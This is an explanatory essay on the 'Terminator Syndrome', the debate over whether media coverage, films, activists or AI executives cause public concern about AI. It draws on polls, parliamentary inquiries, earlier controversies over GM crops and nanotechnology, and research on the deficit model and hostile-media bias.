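# The "Terminator Syndrome": Is Negative Media Coverage to Blame for Public Fear of AI?

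## What the term means and what the public thinks of AI

"Terminator Syndrome" is the belief that negative media coverage is the main reason the public worries about artificial intelligence (AI). The name alludes to the *Terminator* films, which began in 1984 and in which a military computer network turns against humanity and sends humanoid robots to kill the survivors. Garvey and Maskal (2020) coined the term in *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence* for a belief that they thought was keeping AI scientists and developers from talking to journalists and the public. In this sense, the people who have the syndrome are mostly those who build AI, not members of the public who fear it.

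"Terminator Syndrome" is a critic's label that few of the people it describes would accept. The dispute is over whether public concern about AI is mainly a product of negative coverage and frightening messages (the media explanation) or mainly a response to real harms and risks (the risk explanation). A company that accepts the media explanation has a communication problem, but it may have to change what it builds if it accepts the risk explanation.

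### Where the name comes from

The paper appeared online in 2019 and in print in May 2020 in *OMICS: A Journal of Integrative Biology*, an unusual place to publish a study of newspapers. The publisher, Mary Ann Liebert, describes the journal as a forum for "postgenomic biology and medicine" that also covers large-scale social problems. Its editor, Vural Özdemir, had become interested in AI by then. Medical Xpress' *The 'AI turn' for digital health* (2019) reported on his article about the spread of AI and connected devices through health care. Garvey and Maskal's own reason was that health systems were adopting automated tools while media portrayals and public engagement could still shape the technology.

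Colin Garvey taught English in Japan for four years and became a Zen Buddhist monk there. In 2014 he began a doctorate at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in science and technology studies, which examines how societies make and govern technology. By May 2020 he was a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, where he gave the interview in Stanford HAI's *HAI Fellow Colin Garvey* (2020). His co-author, Chandler Maskal, shared Garvey's affiliation on the paper.

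In his dissertation, *Averting a.i. catastrophe*, Garvey (2019) objected that AI scientists and entrepreneurs had long dismissed public concerns as the "irrational fears of an ignorant public duped by an unscrupulous media". He sorted the risks of AI into seven kinds, including military, economic and existential, and argued that a small elite stood to profit while most people bore the danger. He was therefore not neutral, since he already attributed public fear to AI's risks before the paper on news coverage appeared. His earlier view does not invalidate the paper's data, but it explains the barbed name "Terminator Syndrome".

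The name has a second meaning. Garvey and Maskal wrote that unchecked beliefs of this kind can "terminate" broad public engagement on AI before it starts. A researcher who thinks that journalists manufacture fear will avoid them, and will treat a worried question from the public as a symptom of bad reporting instead of answering it. Garvey considered this a safety problem as well as a discourtesy. In the Stanford interview he drew on the work of his doctoral adviser, Ned Woodhouse, who had studied how societies avoided catastrophe with earlier technologies such as nuclear power and counted public deliberation among five strategies that helped.

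Garvey also dislikes the Terminator image. He told Stanford HAI that all-good and all-bad pictures of AI reduce it to one thing and make its course look inevitable, which leaves people with nothing to decide. Someone can find the image misleading and still doubt that it explains public concern.

### Four claims in one belief

People who blame the media seldom set the argument out in steps. It has at least four:

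1. Media coverage of AI is mostly negative.
2. Coverage changes what people think about AI.
3. Coverage is the main cause of public concern, ahead of any other.
4. The concern is therefore largely unwarranted, and better messages would reduce it.

Even if every news story about AI were negative, public opinion might not change, because people might skip the stories, distrust them or have already made up their minds. If coverage does change opinion, the effect could be only a few points in a poll, with most of the concern coming from elsewhere, such as a relative who lost his job or a chatbot that gave bad medical advice.

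The difference between what causes a concern and whether it is justified is the easiest to overlook. Nearly everyone who worried about the hole in the ozone layer in the 1980s had learned of it from the news, and the reports were accurate. Even if all concern about AI came from the media, someone would still have to find out whether the danger was real. The last claim also has two parts, and one could be true without the other. A reassuring campaign might calm people about a real danger, or a groundless fear might persist despite repeated leaflets.

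A later claim can also be true even if an earlier one is false. Coverage could be positive on average, yet people might remember a few frightening headlines and overlook hundreds of cheerful product stories. Garvey and Maskal tested only whether news coverage is negative, and found no support for that. Their result weakens the usual form of the belief, but it is compatible with the view that a few vivid stories cause the fear.

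The remedy in the fourth claim has current advocates. Rutgers University's *Samuel and Colleagues Examine the Rise of AI Phobia* describes a study in which the researchers recommend countering "fear-driven narratives" with responsible news coverage and broad education about AI. They warn that such narratives could otherwise lead to policies that stunt AI's growth.

### What counts as "the media"

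In the week *Terminator: Dark Fate* opened in 2019, BBC News' *Why Terminator* collected AI researchers' complaints about the films and about news coverage. The article compared the films' effect on opinions about AI to the effect of *Jaws* on opinions about sharks. News picture desks had put stills from the films on stories about fairly small technical advances, and Neil Lawrence, a machine learning professor at Cambridge, said he assumed such stories were clickbait. Joanna Bryson, then at the University of Bath, wanted journalists to show the cubicles of the people who develop AI. The article also pointed to Elon Musk, who had called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes".

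Films, news reports, social media posts and Musk's remark are separate possible sources of public fear. Films are fiction, and a study of newspapers can't show whether they are to blame. A news report has a writer and an editor who chose its angle, while social media posts often have no editor. Musk's remark came from a technology executive, and reporters repeated it.

Remarks by people in the industry are the hardest to classify. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported for the Associated Press that even leaders of companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Counting such a story as media negativity blames journalists for a frightening message they only reported, but leaving it out underestimates how much alarm reaches people through the news.

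Researchers who study coverage usually measure its sentiment or its frames. Sentiment is how positive or negative the language is, and software can score it automatically. A frame is the angle from which a text presents its subject. *Reporting of screening and diagnostic AI*, a study of health news, relies on Robert Entman's account, in which writers create a frame by what they stress and what they leave out. Sentiment and framing can point readers to different conclusions. An upbeat article about a firm that has replaced half its call-centre staff with software might score as positive and still worry many readers.

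The level of public concern about AI and the rise in that concern may have different causes. The Terminator has been on cinema screens for four decades, so it might help explain why unease about AI is common. But something so constant cannot by itself explain why the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI grew from 37% in November 2021 to 52% in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). A burst of alarming headlines might explain an increase, but not the 37% who were already more concerned than excited a year before ChatGPT came out.

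### How concerned Americans are

Opinion varies between countries, and the fullest recent evidence comes from the United States. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), published on the website Our World in Data, compares five surveys. It includes only surveys that recruit people at random, because polls that anyone can join may be badly wrong. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew asked a random panel the same question, it found 3%.

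In all five surveys, more people gave a negative view of AI than a positive one, but the size of the gap depends on the question. Pew asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Over a third chose the middle answer, and 9% were mainly excited. The positive share was also 9% in the survey by Gallup and Bentley University, and Semafor reported that nearly four in ten respondents said AI does more harm than good. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked about AI's impact on the country over ten years and also offered a middle answer. In the fifth survey, which Ipsos ran for ABC News and the *Washington Post*, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

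Quinnipiac University's pollsters ask whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives, and they offer no middle answer. In the September edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 53% expected more harm and 34% more good. The negative share is almost the same as Pew's, but the positive share is nearly four times as large. Some of the people who choose "equally" in Pew's survey may choose "more good" when an interviewer offers no middle answer, although the two questions also differ in other ways.

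Questions about the speed of AI development give steadier results. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center, a joint project of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In that poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a poll from seven months earlier that included "not sure" as an answer. Although 16% chose that option, 63% still chose "too quickly".

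| Poll (2026) | Question, in paraphrase | Negative | Positive | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | Does more AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 52% | 9% | 37% equally both |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | Will AI's impact on the US over ten years be negative or positive? | 42% | 17% | 32% equal, 9% not sure |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Will AI do more harm or more good in your day-to-day life? | 53% | 34% | 13% no opinion |
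| AP-NORC (Ortutay and Sanders), September | Is AI developing too fast or too slowly? | 64% too fast | 8% too slowly | 27% about right |
| Pew Research Center, February | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 63% too quickly | 2% too slowly | 19% about right, 16% not sure |

The most dramatic figure comes from Quinnipiac's September poll, which asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In response, 38% said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser takes the total of 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That seems fair, but because the question says "could potentially", people could express concern without thinking the threat likely. Someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred can reasonably be very concerned. The poll also followed a series of public warnings about rogue AI agents,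 meaning systems that act on their own and escape control.

In the same Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% of respondents worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents. The Terminator scenario, in which machines turn on their makers, is therefore a common worry but not the leading one. A larger share of respondents, 74%, had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

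University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reported an exception to Roser's title. When asked specifically about AI in science and technology, 45.4% of respondents agreed that it would make life better for the average person, while 34.9% agreed that it would make life worse. Even so, 69.5% expected harmful unintended outcomes. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reported optimism about scientific advances alongside worry about jobs, and a preference for slowing AI development over stopping it.

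People who are concerned about AI may not treat it as a political priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. In the poll, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, and 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all the voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI among their top two issues.

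## The case that media coverage and frightening messages are to blame

The media explanation is more than a decade old, and its proponents have blamed different groups over time. Around 2015 they mostly blamed journalists and filmmakers. From 2023 some blamed activists and the reporters who quoted them, and in 2026 several powerful people in the industry blamed the heads of other AI companies. Others say the industry is bad at advertising its benefits.

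### Journalists and films

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, released an open letter about making AI safe. The institute had just held a three-day conference in Puerto Rico for about 70 researchers and had invited no reporters. The letter was mild, mentioning "potential pitfalls" and looking forward to "maximizing the societal benefit of AI". CNET and BBC News still ran alarming headlines about it, and Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) accused journalists of lying to their readers.

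According to the writer, such stories came about when a reporter read the letter online, interviewed nobody involved, pasted in old quotations from Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of them an AI researcher, and added a frightening headline. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to the letter, complained that the popular press "goes for this really extreme angle of superintelligence, and AI taking over". Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses human abilities. Selman said it was "not that big of a worry for us".

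The writer soon corrected the accusation, admitting in an update to having underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence. Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants and spoke of outcomes from which civilisation might not recover. The reporters had exaggerated the letter, but they were closer to the views of some people behind it than the writer had acknowledged. Selman also proved too reassuring when he doubted that computers would become great programmers or mathematicians. AI systems have since become very good at both.

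Zachary Lipton, then a doctoral student in machine learning in San Diego, argued in *The AI Misinformation Epidemic*, a 2017 post on Approximately Correct, the blog he had founded, that the public combined "interest with ignorance", which created a market for bad stories. In his experience as a blogger, articles about deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, drew roughly ten times as many readers as other articles on data science. He said that charlatans and journalists who didn't understand the subject met this demand. Lipton feared for democracy because voters and politicians who don't understand machine learning can hardly regulate it well. The journalist Oscar Schwartz wrote in a *Guardian* essay, quoted in Memex's *The unhinged discourse around AI*, that a growing number of researchers shared Lipton's frustration.

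But Lipton was complaining about inaccuracy rather than negativity. His targets included self-appointed "AI influencers", futurists with quasi-religious prophecies and journalists who overstated how closely neural networks resemble brains. Much of that makes AI look more impressive than it is. InfoQ's *AI Misinformation Epidemic* (2017) set his post beside an investor's remark that anything with machine learning or blockchain in it was valued at two to five times as much. Years later, Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* quoted David Reid, a professor of AI in Liverpool, who gave media reporting "around two out of ten". Reid wanted more nuance, not necessarily more favourable coverage.

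The House of Lords' *AI in the UK* (2018) contains the clearest statement of the media explanation from this period. For the report, a committee of the upper house of the British parliament spent months questioning researchers, companies and journalists. Many witnesses connected with AI development told the committee that the public had an unduly negative view of AI, which had "largely been created by Hollywood depictions and sensationalist, inaccurate media reporting". They said this distortion frightened people and drew attention away from immediate threats to remote ones. They also feared a repeat of the hostility to genetically modified crops in the 1990s and 2000s, and some wanted public engagement to build trust in AI and prevent a backlash from hindering their work.

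Other witnesses blamed AI developers. Kathleen Richardson and Nika Mahnič argued that scientists exaggerated AI's potential to win research grants. David Spiegelhalter, then president of the Royal Statistical Society, agreed that the media published "utter puff" about AI but asked why researchers weren't working with journalists to get better stories out. The committee was milder than the witnesses who blamed Hollywood. It called media coverage "extensive and important" and only occasionally sensationalist, and advised the government not to promote an entirely positive view of AI.

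Holmes, a member of the committee, had some reason to sympathise with the complaint. In a later debate, *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report*, Holmes recalled that the press had wanted to focus on one line from all the material the committee released, something like "Killer robots will destroy humanity, says Lords committee".

In December 2018 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published a more careful account with a Cambridge research centre, *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*. It drew on four workshops with more than 150 experts, and warned that "false fears" could misdirect public debate, lead to over-regulation and cause people to miss out on useful technology. It also warned that false hopes can inflate an investment bubble and damage public confidence when the bubble bursts. Some participants thought fear of nuclear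 power had been partly helpful, because it pushed engineers to take safety seriously. The Royal Society considered control of public narratives "neither achievable nor desirable" and recommended a wider range of stories and more public dialogue.

Politicians kept repeating the simpler version. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate* (2018) records that when the Lords debated their committee's findings in November 2018, Lord Suri blamed films from *The Terminator* to the *Avengers* series for the habit of seeing AI as the enemy. LBC's *Hollywood has ‘helped to fan flames of fear about AI’, peers hear* (2024) describes a similar speech more than five years later, in which the speaker said Hollywood had inflamed the minds of "engineers, computer scientists and super-geeks".

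### Activists and the reporters who quote them

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 set off a new burst of frightening headlines. Columbia Journalism Review collected examples such as "Meet ChatGPT, the scarily intelligent robot who can do your job better than you". In June 2023 *TIME* magazine put "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had studied public debate about technology for two decades, set out to learn who was pushing this message into the mainstream.

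In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Weiss-Blatt attributes the panic to two overlapping movements. The rationality movement, which formed around online forums such as LessWrong, tries to improve human reasoning. Effective altruists try to direct charity where it will do the most good. Leading figures in both movements believe that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Weiss-Blatt holds three donors, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, responsible for the spread of hundreds of organisations devoted to that danger. She objects that journalists quote the warnings but seldom mention the movements or their funding.

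Weiss-Blatt asks reporters to explain who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for the work. Readers would benefit from knowing, for instance, that the Future of Life Institute, which lobbies for strict rules on AI, received over half a billion dollars from a cryptocurrency donation in 2021. A warning can still be true whoever pays for it. Weiss-Blatt shows that wealthy people funded the warnings and that many people read them, but she doesn't show that the warnings changed readers' minds.

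Weiss-Blatt also quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, boasting in November 2024 that ideas from the forum had heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. If he is right, some of the people building AI may share the fears that she attributes to activists.

### The leaders of AI companies

By 2026 executives were giving such warnings themselves. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow the development of more capable models so safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI began to speak in similar terms. Other executives were annoyed. In August Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, published a 6,500-word essay about the abundance AI could bring. *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody’s So Mad About AI* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that he was surprised the talk from many people developing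 AI was "so filled with doom". Wilkins thought the essay missed the point, because people were angry about AI-generated junk and data centres near their homes.

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which supplies the chips behind much of the AI boom. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reported a television interview in which Huang called predictions of an AI catastrophe by 2030 "irresponsible" and accused the people making them of "stirring fear across America". He accepted that concerns about AI safety were legitimate, but thought companies should put their engineers to work on safety instead of scaring people. He also suspected a motive, telling viewers that the companies were really "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have".

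Two days later, Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, covered a podcast in which Huang said that predictions of doom "are hurtful". For example, he said, young people might decide against college because they expect AI to take the jobs they would train for. When the host asked about an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that AI has a 10% to 20% chance of causing societal collapse, Huang said the number had no basis in science. Hinton had already described such estimates as a "wild guess", so the two men partly agree. But if nobody has the evidence to calculate the odds, Huang has no better basis for saying there is a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. He also has a commercial interest, since a slowdown in AI development could reduce demand for Nvidia's chips.

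*Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that lawmakers and the White House had come to see AI leaders as a political liability. Political Wire's *AI Leaders Become a Political Liability* (2026) quotes Curi's report that talk of digital sentience and global catastrophe was turning a complicated debate about regulation into "an impossible moral panic". Even officials who favoured AI wanted its founders to be quiet and build safe products.

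Blaming AI leaders for public fear shifts much of the responsibility away from journalists. In 2015, critics could say that reporters had ignored the experts and quoted celebrities. But Amodei runs a company that builds AI, so critics who object when a reporter accurately quotes him on its dangers must argue that the warning itself is false or reckless.

The concession also makes the media explanation harder to separate from the risk explanation. As with the ozone hole, most people can't check the danger themselves and rely on those who know more. If people become worried because the builders of a technology say it is dangerous, their worry comes from a message, but that message is also evidence about the risk. Critics who call the concern unwarranted have to show that the builders are wrong or insincere.

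### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, lists the motives that cynics attribute to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies may want to make their products look powerful, or to distract from present problems such as plagiarism and water use. The most popular theory is regulatory capture, in which rules meant to protect the public end up protecting big companies from competition. On this theory, if AI is very dangerous, governments might let only a few well-connected firms build it. Alexander rejects all these explanations.

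Alexander argues first that experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation, over half saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. People who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer, but the result is hard to reconcile with *Popular Science*'s 2015 statement that extremely concerned researchers were a tiny minority. Alexander also points to Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning and now campaign about its dangers. Hinton is a weaker example of an outside expert than Bengio because he worked at Google until 2023, though he left to speak out. LeCun, who runs his own AI company, says he isn't worried.

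Alexander also cites the executives' pasts. Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence in a 62-page debate in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in the technology industry. In a 2017 podcast, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he said he hoped companies could learn to cooperate on safety as more of them entered the field. His 2026 call for a coordinated slowdown follows naturally from that. Alexander adds that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". The reaction in Washington gives him some support, since the warnings had irritated even officials friendly to the industry.

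Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, thinks warnings about AI's dangers help to sell it, whether or not the speaker intends this, though he accepts that the risks may be real. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) responds to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September and insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio argues that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising". OpenAI and Anthropic were considering stock market listings that might value them at a trillion dollars, and investors at that price expect an extraordinarily powerful product. A warning that AI could end civilisation makes it sound that powerful.

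Alexander and Serazio can therefore both be right. Alexander's evidence that the warnings are sincere is strong for Amodei, who held his views long before he had anything to sell, but it doesn't rule out that the warnings benefit his company. Serazio's argument is about who benefits, and it would apply equally to a sincere warning. It gives little support to Huang's case, which depends on the speakers having ulterior motives or being wrong about the danger.

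Public opinion is also a problem for the sales theory. A story about terrifying power might impress investors and corporate customers, but Serazio himself calls AI "deeply unpopular" with the public. If fear helps sales, it does so among a small group of buyers, while most other people dislike what they hear.

### Poor marketing

After the US elections of November 2026 revealed widespread hostility to data centres, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, blamed the industry's messages more generally. He told Axios, in remarks quoted in TechRadar's *‘Our industry does a terrible job of marketing our benefits’*, that people in the industry discuss the negatives without the positives, and that listeners are more likely to fix on the negatives. On this account, the public could have too gloomy a picture of AI even if coverage were perfectly fair, because nobody had explained what AI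 was good for.

Witnesses in the Lords inquiry had made a similar point about GM crops. The companies behind them struggled to explain what ordinary shoppers would gain, and people concluded that large corporations would benefit most. But the committee drew a different lesson than Schmidt did. It told AI businesses to pass the benefits on to consumers through new products and cheaper, better services, so its demand covered companies' actions as well as their messaging.

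The industry has also been advertising AI to the public. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials, which invited viewers to let AI organise their book clubs or write their children's fan letters. TechRadar also replied to Schmidt that millions of people have used ChatGPT or Google's Gemini and can appreciate the benefits while disliking other things about AI. Schmidt's remedy would work only if publicity changes minds, which researchers can test by experiment.

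### Why the explanation is plausible

All these versions share the same basic reasoning, whichever culprit they blame, and it begins with the public's ignorance of AI. The Royal Society argued that because people knew little about the technology, they based their expectations on their experience of existing applications and on prevalent stories about the future. In a 2017 survey that the Lords committee cited, 76% of British respondents had heard of computers that can recognise speech and answer questions, but just 9% had heard the term "machine learning". People who know a technology mostly by hearsay are likely to take their opinions from whoever is talking about it.

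This supports the claim that coverage changes what people think. It is also the best available support for the claim that coverage is the main cause of concern, because it rules out the chief alternative, direct experience. The argument was stronger in 2017 than it is now that millions of people use chatbots. It still applies to the most extreme fears, because nobody has experience of superintelligence and people learn little about the chance of extinction from using a chatbot to write emails. It does not show whether coverage is negative or whether the fears are justified.

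The next link in the argument is that bad news attracts readers. Weiss-Blatt reports that a *Guardian* writer's article on worst-case scenarios for AI drew five times as many readers as his article on the best cases. An essay calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the *Financial Times* website on the day it appeared. Editors who want readers therefore have a reason to choose frightening stories. This supports the claim that coverage is mostly negative, but only a count of published stories can settle the matter. Some of the usual evidence also concerns AI stories in general. Sarah O'Connor of the *Financial Times* told the Lords committee that putting robots or AI in a headline guaranteed twice as many clicks, which presumably applies to headlines about helpful robots too. Readers may also choose grim stories because they are already worried, in which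 case the concern came before the coverage.

Films give people frightening images of AI. The Royal Society gave practical reasons why so many of these films are dark: a story needs conflict, a perfect world makes a dull plot, and studios prefer to finance films that resemble earlier successes. News stories carry Terminator stills partly because hurried news desks choose familiar images. Benj Edwards, a technology reporter whom Weiss-Blatt interviewed, said people who grew up with such films had been "primed and conditioned" to expect an AI takeover.

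In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 British adults and asked how they would describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 25% mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction and two named *The Terminator*. The researchers warned that these numbers were too small to support conclusions about the influence of films. Someone might also picture a robot because of a film without naming it, and the question was about what AI is, not why people fear it.

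Another part of the survey fits the media explanation less well. Cave and colleagues described eight possible futures and asked people whether they had heard of each "in the media or in conversation" and how they felt about it. Of those surveyed, 44% had heard of the machine uprising and 45% were concerned about it. Only 20% had heard the idea that people might come to prefer AI's company to other people's, yet 51% were concerned about it.

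| Possible future | Had heard of it | Concerned about it |
|---|---|---|
| People rely too much on machines, which replace them in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% |
| Computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% |
| People prefer interacting with AI to interacting with humans | 20% | 51% |
| People become more machine than human | 13% | 38% |

A one-sentence description was therefore enough to concern many people about a future they did not recall hearing about before the survey. This fits the view that short messages can frighten people, but it counts against the idea that concern requires years of hostile headlines or films about killer robots.

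The last link in the argument is the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind. A plane crash is easy to picture, so nervous passengers may overestimate the danger of flying. If the same applies to AI, decades of films that made a robot war easy to imagine may also have made it seem more likely than it is. This is the only link that directly supports the claim that public concern is exaggerated.

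The same habit of mind can make people underestimate dangers that are hard to picture. The Royal Society named several that are hard to turn into a gripping story, including biased decisions by algorithms, loss of privacy and fragile digital infrastructure. Vivid films might lead people to worry too much about killer robots and too little about a flawed program that rejects their loan applications. Correcting both mistakes would change what people worry about but might leave them just as worried overall.

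## Why the belief appeals to AI researchers and companies

The availability heuristic might explain why members of the public overestimate the dangers of AI. Social scientists have also tried to explain why experts blame the media when people distrust a technology. Long before ChatGPT, they noticed this habit among promoters of genetically modified crops and nanotechnology.

### The same complaint about earlier technologies

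Some of the Lords committee's witnesses had recalled the troubles of genetically modified (GM) crops, whose promoters also blamed journalists. In *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe*, Marris, Wynne and colleagues (2001) compared what officials, scientists and biotechnology firms believed about the public with what ordinary people said in focus groups in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. They listed ten common beliefs that they called "myths" because the people who held them repeated them without checking them. These included the beliefs that public ignorance of scientific facts was the root of the problem and that the public is "a malleable victim of distorting sensationalist media". Scientists complained that journalists garbled the facts and paid more attention to activists than to serious researchers, and they often proposed "media observatories" to expose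 the errors.

The promoters were right that people in the focus groups knew little about genetic engineering. But much of the participants' worry was about how institutions behave. They remembered the scandal over BSE (mad cow disease) and many other affairs, and expected regulators to act the same way again. They didn't demand zero risk, but they distrusted officials who denied any uncertainty. Their reasoning was much the same whether the media were covering GM food heavily or hardly at all, which is hard to explain if their ideas came from the coverage.

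Marris and colleagues did not study the media directly, and they admitted concentrating on the beliefs that their focus groups contradicted. A few dozen discussions can't establish what people in five countries think, so "myth" is a strong word for the result. Three years later, Mayer and Stirling (2004) wrote in *GM crops* that some people in the debate still saw the public as misled by campaign groups, or by newspapers chasing circulation.

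Marris and colleagues also argued that such beliefs survived because decision-makers seldom met ordinary people in their work and instead learned about public opinion from polls with closed questions, from campaigners and from the news. Someone who learns what the public thinks by reading newspapers will easily conclude that the newspapers caused those opinions.

Nanotechnologists, who work with matter at the scale of billionths of a metre, drew their own lesson from the GM dispute. *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006), by Arie Rip, a philosopher of science at the University of Twente, describes the "folk theories" that guided them. The blog post *Nanophobia-phobia?* (2006) explains that these are generalisations with some basis in experience, but not necessarily checked. One is that the public greets each new technology with "wow" and later recoils with "yuck", as it supposedly did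 with GM crops.

In *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists*, the physicist Richard Jones retells Rip's best example. Many people in nanotechnology feared that a film of *Prey*, Michael Crichton's thriller about a swarm of tiny machines that escapes human control, would cause a major backlash. Rip thought they were attributing far more fear to the public than surveys had found. He called their fear of the public's fear "nanophobia-phobia".

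AI researchers are right that the public is concerned about AI, as polls show, but they may be wrong about the source of that concern. The complaint about media coverage may recur because journalists sensationalise every new technology, or because experts in every field are inclined to blame journalists.

### The deficit model

The deficit model is the assumption that people oppose a technology because they lack correct information about it. It leads naturally to blaming the media. If accurate information would reassure people and they are still worried, someone must have misinformed them, and journalists are the obvious source.

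One British health researcher quoted in *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI* (Samuel, Diedericks and Derrick, 2020) described almost exactly this chain of thought. The researcher would sit down with people who misunderstood what AI can do, explain the process and show them "how distorted the media gets" when it is worried about AI.

Critics of science communication coined the term "deficit model" for an attitude they attributed to scientists, and researchers only later looked for evidence of it. In *The lure of rationality*, Simis, Madden and colleagues (2016) asked why the model persists when studies have shown that communicating science to the public is more complicated than it assumes. They thought scientific training was partly responsible, because it leads scientists to believe that the public processes information rationally. On this view, scientists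 who blame the media may think highly of the public's reasoning and expect people to agree with the experts once they have the facts.

Simis and colleagues found that scientists' belief in a public knowledge deficit was closely tied to how they saw the individuals who make up the public. They also argued that this deficit model lasts because it can easily influence policy. A ministry that accepts it can order a leaflet or a school programme, but it is much less clear what the ministry should order if people object to who profits from a technology or who would pay for an accident.

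The assumption is sometimes correct. A patient who thinks that software alone will decide whether she has cancer may relax when she learns that a doctor checks every scan. But not all concern comes from a misunderstanding like hers, and only experiments can show how often information changes attitudes.

### The hostile media effect

In September 1982, soon after the Israeli army moved into west Beirut, Lebanese militiamen massacred civilians in two refugee camps in the city. Vallone, Ross and Lepper, in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), used American television coverage of the massacre to study how partisans see the news. They showed the same 36 minutes of network reports to 144 Stanford students, who then rated the coverage. Of these students, 68 had described themselves as generally pro-Israeli, 27 as pro-Arab and 49 as neutral or mixed.

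| Average answer | Pro-Israeli students | Neutral students | Pro-Arab students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall bias (1 = against Israel, 5 = fair, 9 = for Israel) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Share of references to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| Share of references to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Share of neutral viewers who would become more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

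Each side thought the coverage they had just watched favoured the other. The pro-Arab students even recalled far more favourable references to Israel than the pro-Israeli students did. These different memories explained only part of the disagreement, because the two sides still disagreed about whether the coverage was fair after Vallone and colleagues adjusted for what each student remembered. People who are sure that the truth is nearly all on one side will think an even-handed report is slanted.

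An AI researcher who considers a robot takeover absurd might feel that an article quoting one believer and one sceptic gives half its space to nonsense, though most readers would call it balanced. The researcher may also remember one story illustrated with a still from The Terminator and forget ten about hospital scanners.

On both sides of the conflict, the students who rated their own knowledge of it highest saw the most bias against their own side. They also tended to be the most emotionally involved, so the study can't fully separate the effects of knowledge and emotion. AI researchers are both knowledgeable about AI and emotionally involved in it.

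Vallone and colleagues had no independent measure of whether the coverage was fair, and the neutral students' ratings were closer to those of the pro-Israeli group. The effect seems to require strong feelings. After the 1980 presidential election, the same team asked supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan, few of whom still cared about the campaign, to rate newspaper and magazine articles and found no general tendency to see hostile bias.

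An AI researcher who sees the work as ordinary statistics may be no more partisan than those voters were. The obvious way to test for the hostile media effect would be to show developers and safety campaigners the same AI stories. Garvey and Maskal measured the language of news stories, not researchers' reactions to them, so their result can't show that the effect is present.

### The third-person effect

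The Stanford students on both sides also expected the news to turn neutral viewers against their cause. Phillips Davison had named this kind of expectation two years earlier in *The Third-Person Effect in Communication* (1983). He proposed that people expect a persuasive message to affect others more than themselves, and that they sometimes act on this expectation. The message may then have consequences even if it persuades nobody. Davison supported the idea with several small experiments and applied it to censors, who never admit that the material has influenced them but worry about other people's "impressionable minds".

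The blog post *The Third Person Effect* reproduces another of his examples. In two American surveys in 1945, nearly four in five respondents said the mass killing of Jews in Europe had not changed their attitudes towards Jews in the United States. But in one of the surveys, over half of the respondents expected other people's attitudes to change, for better or worse.

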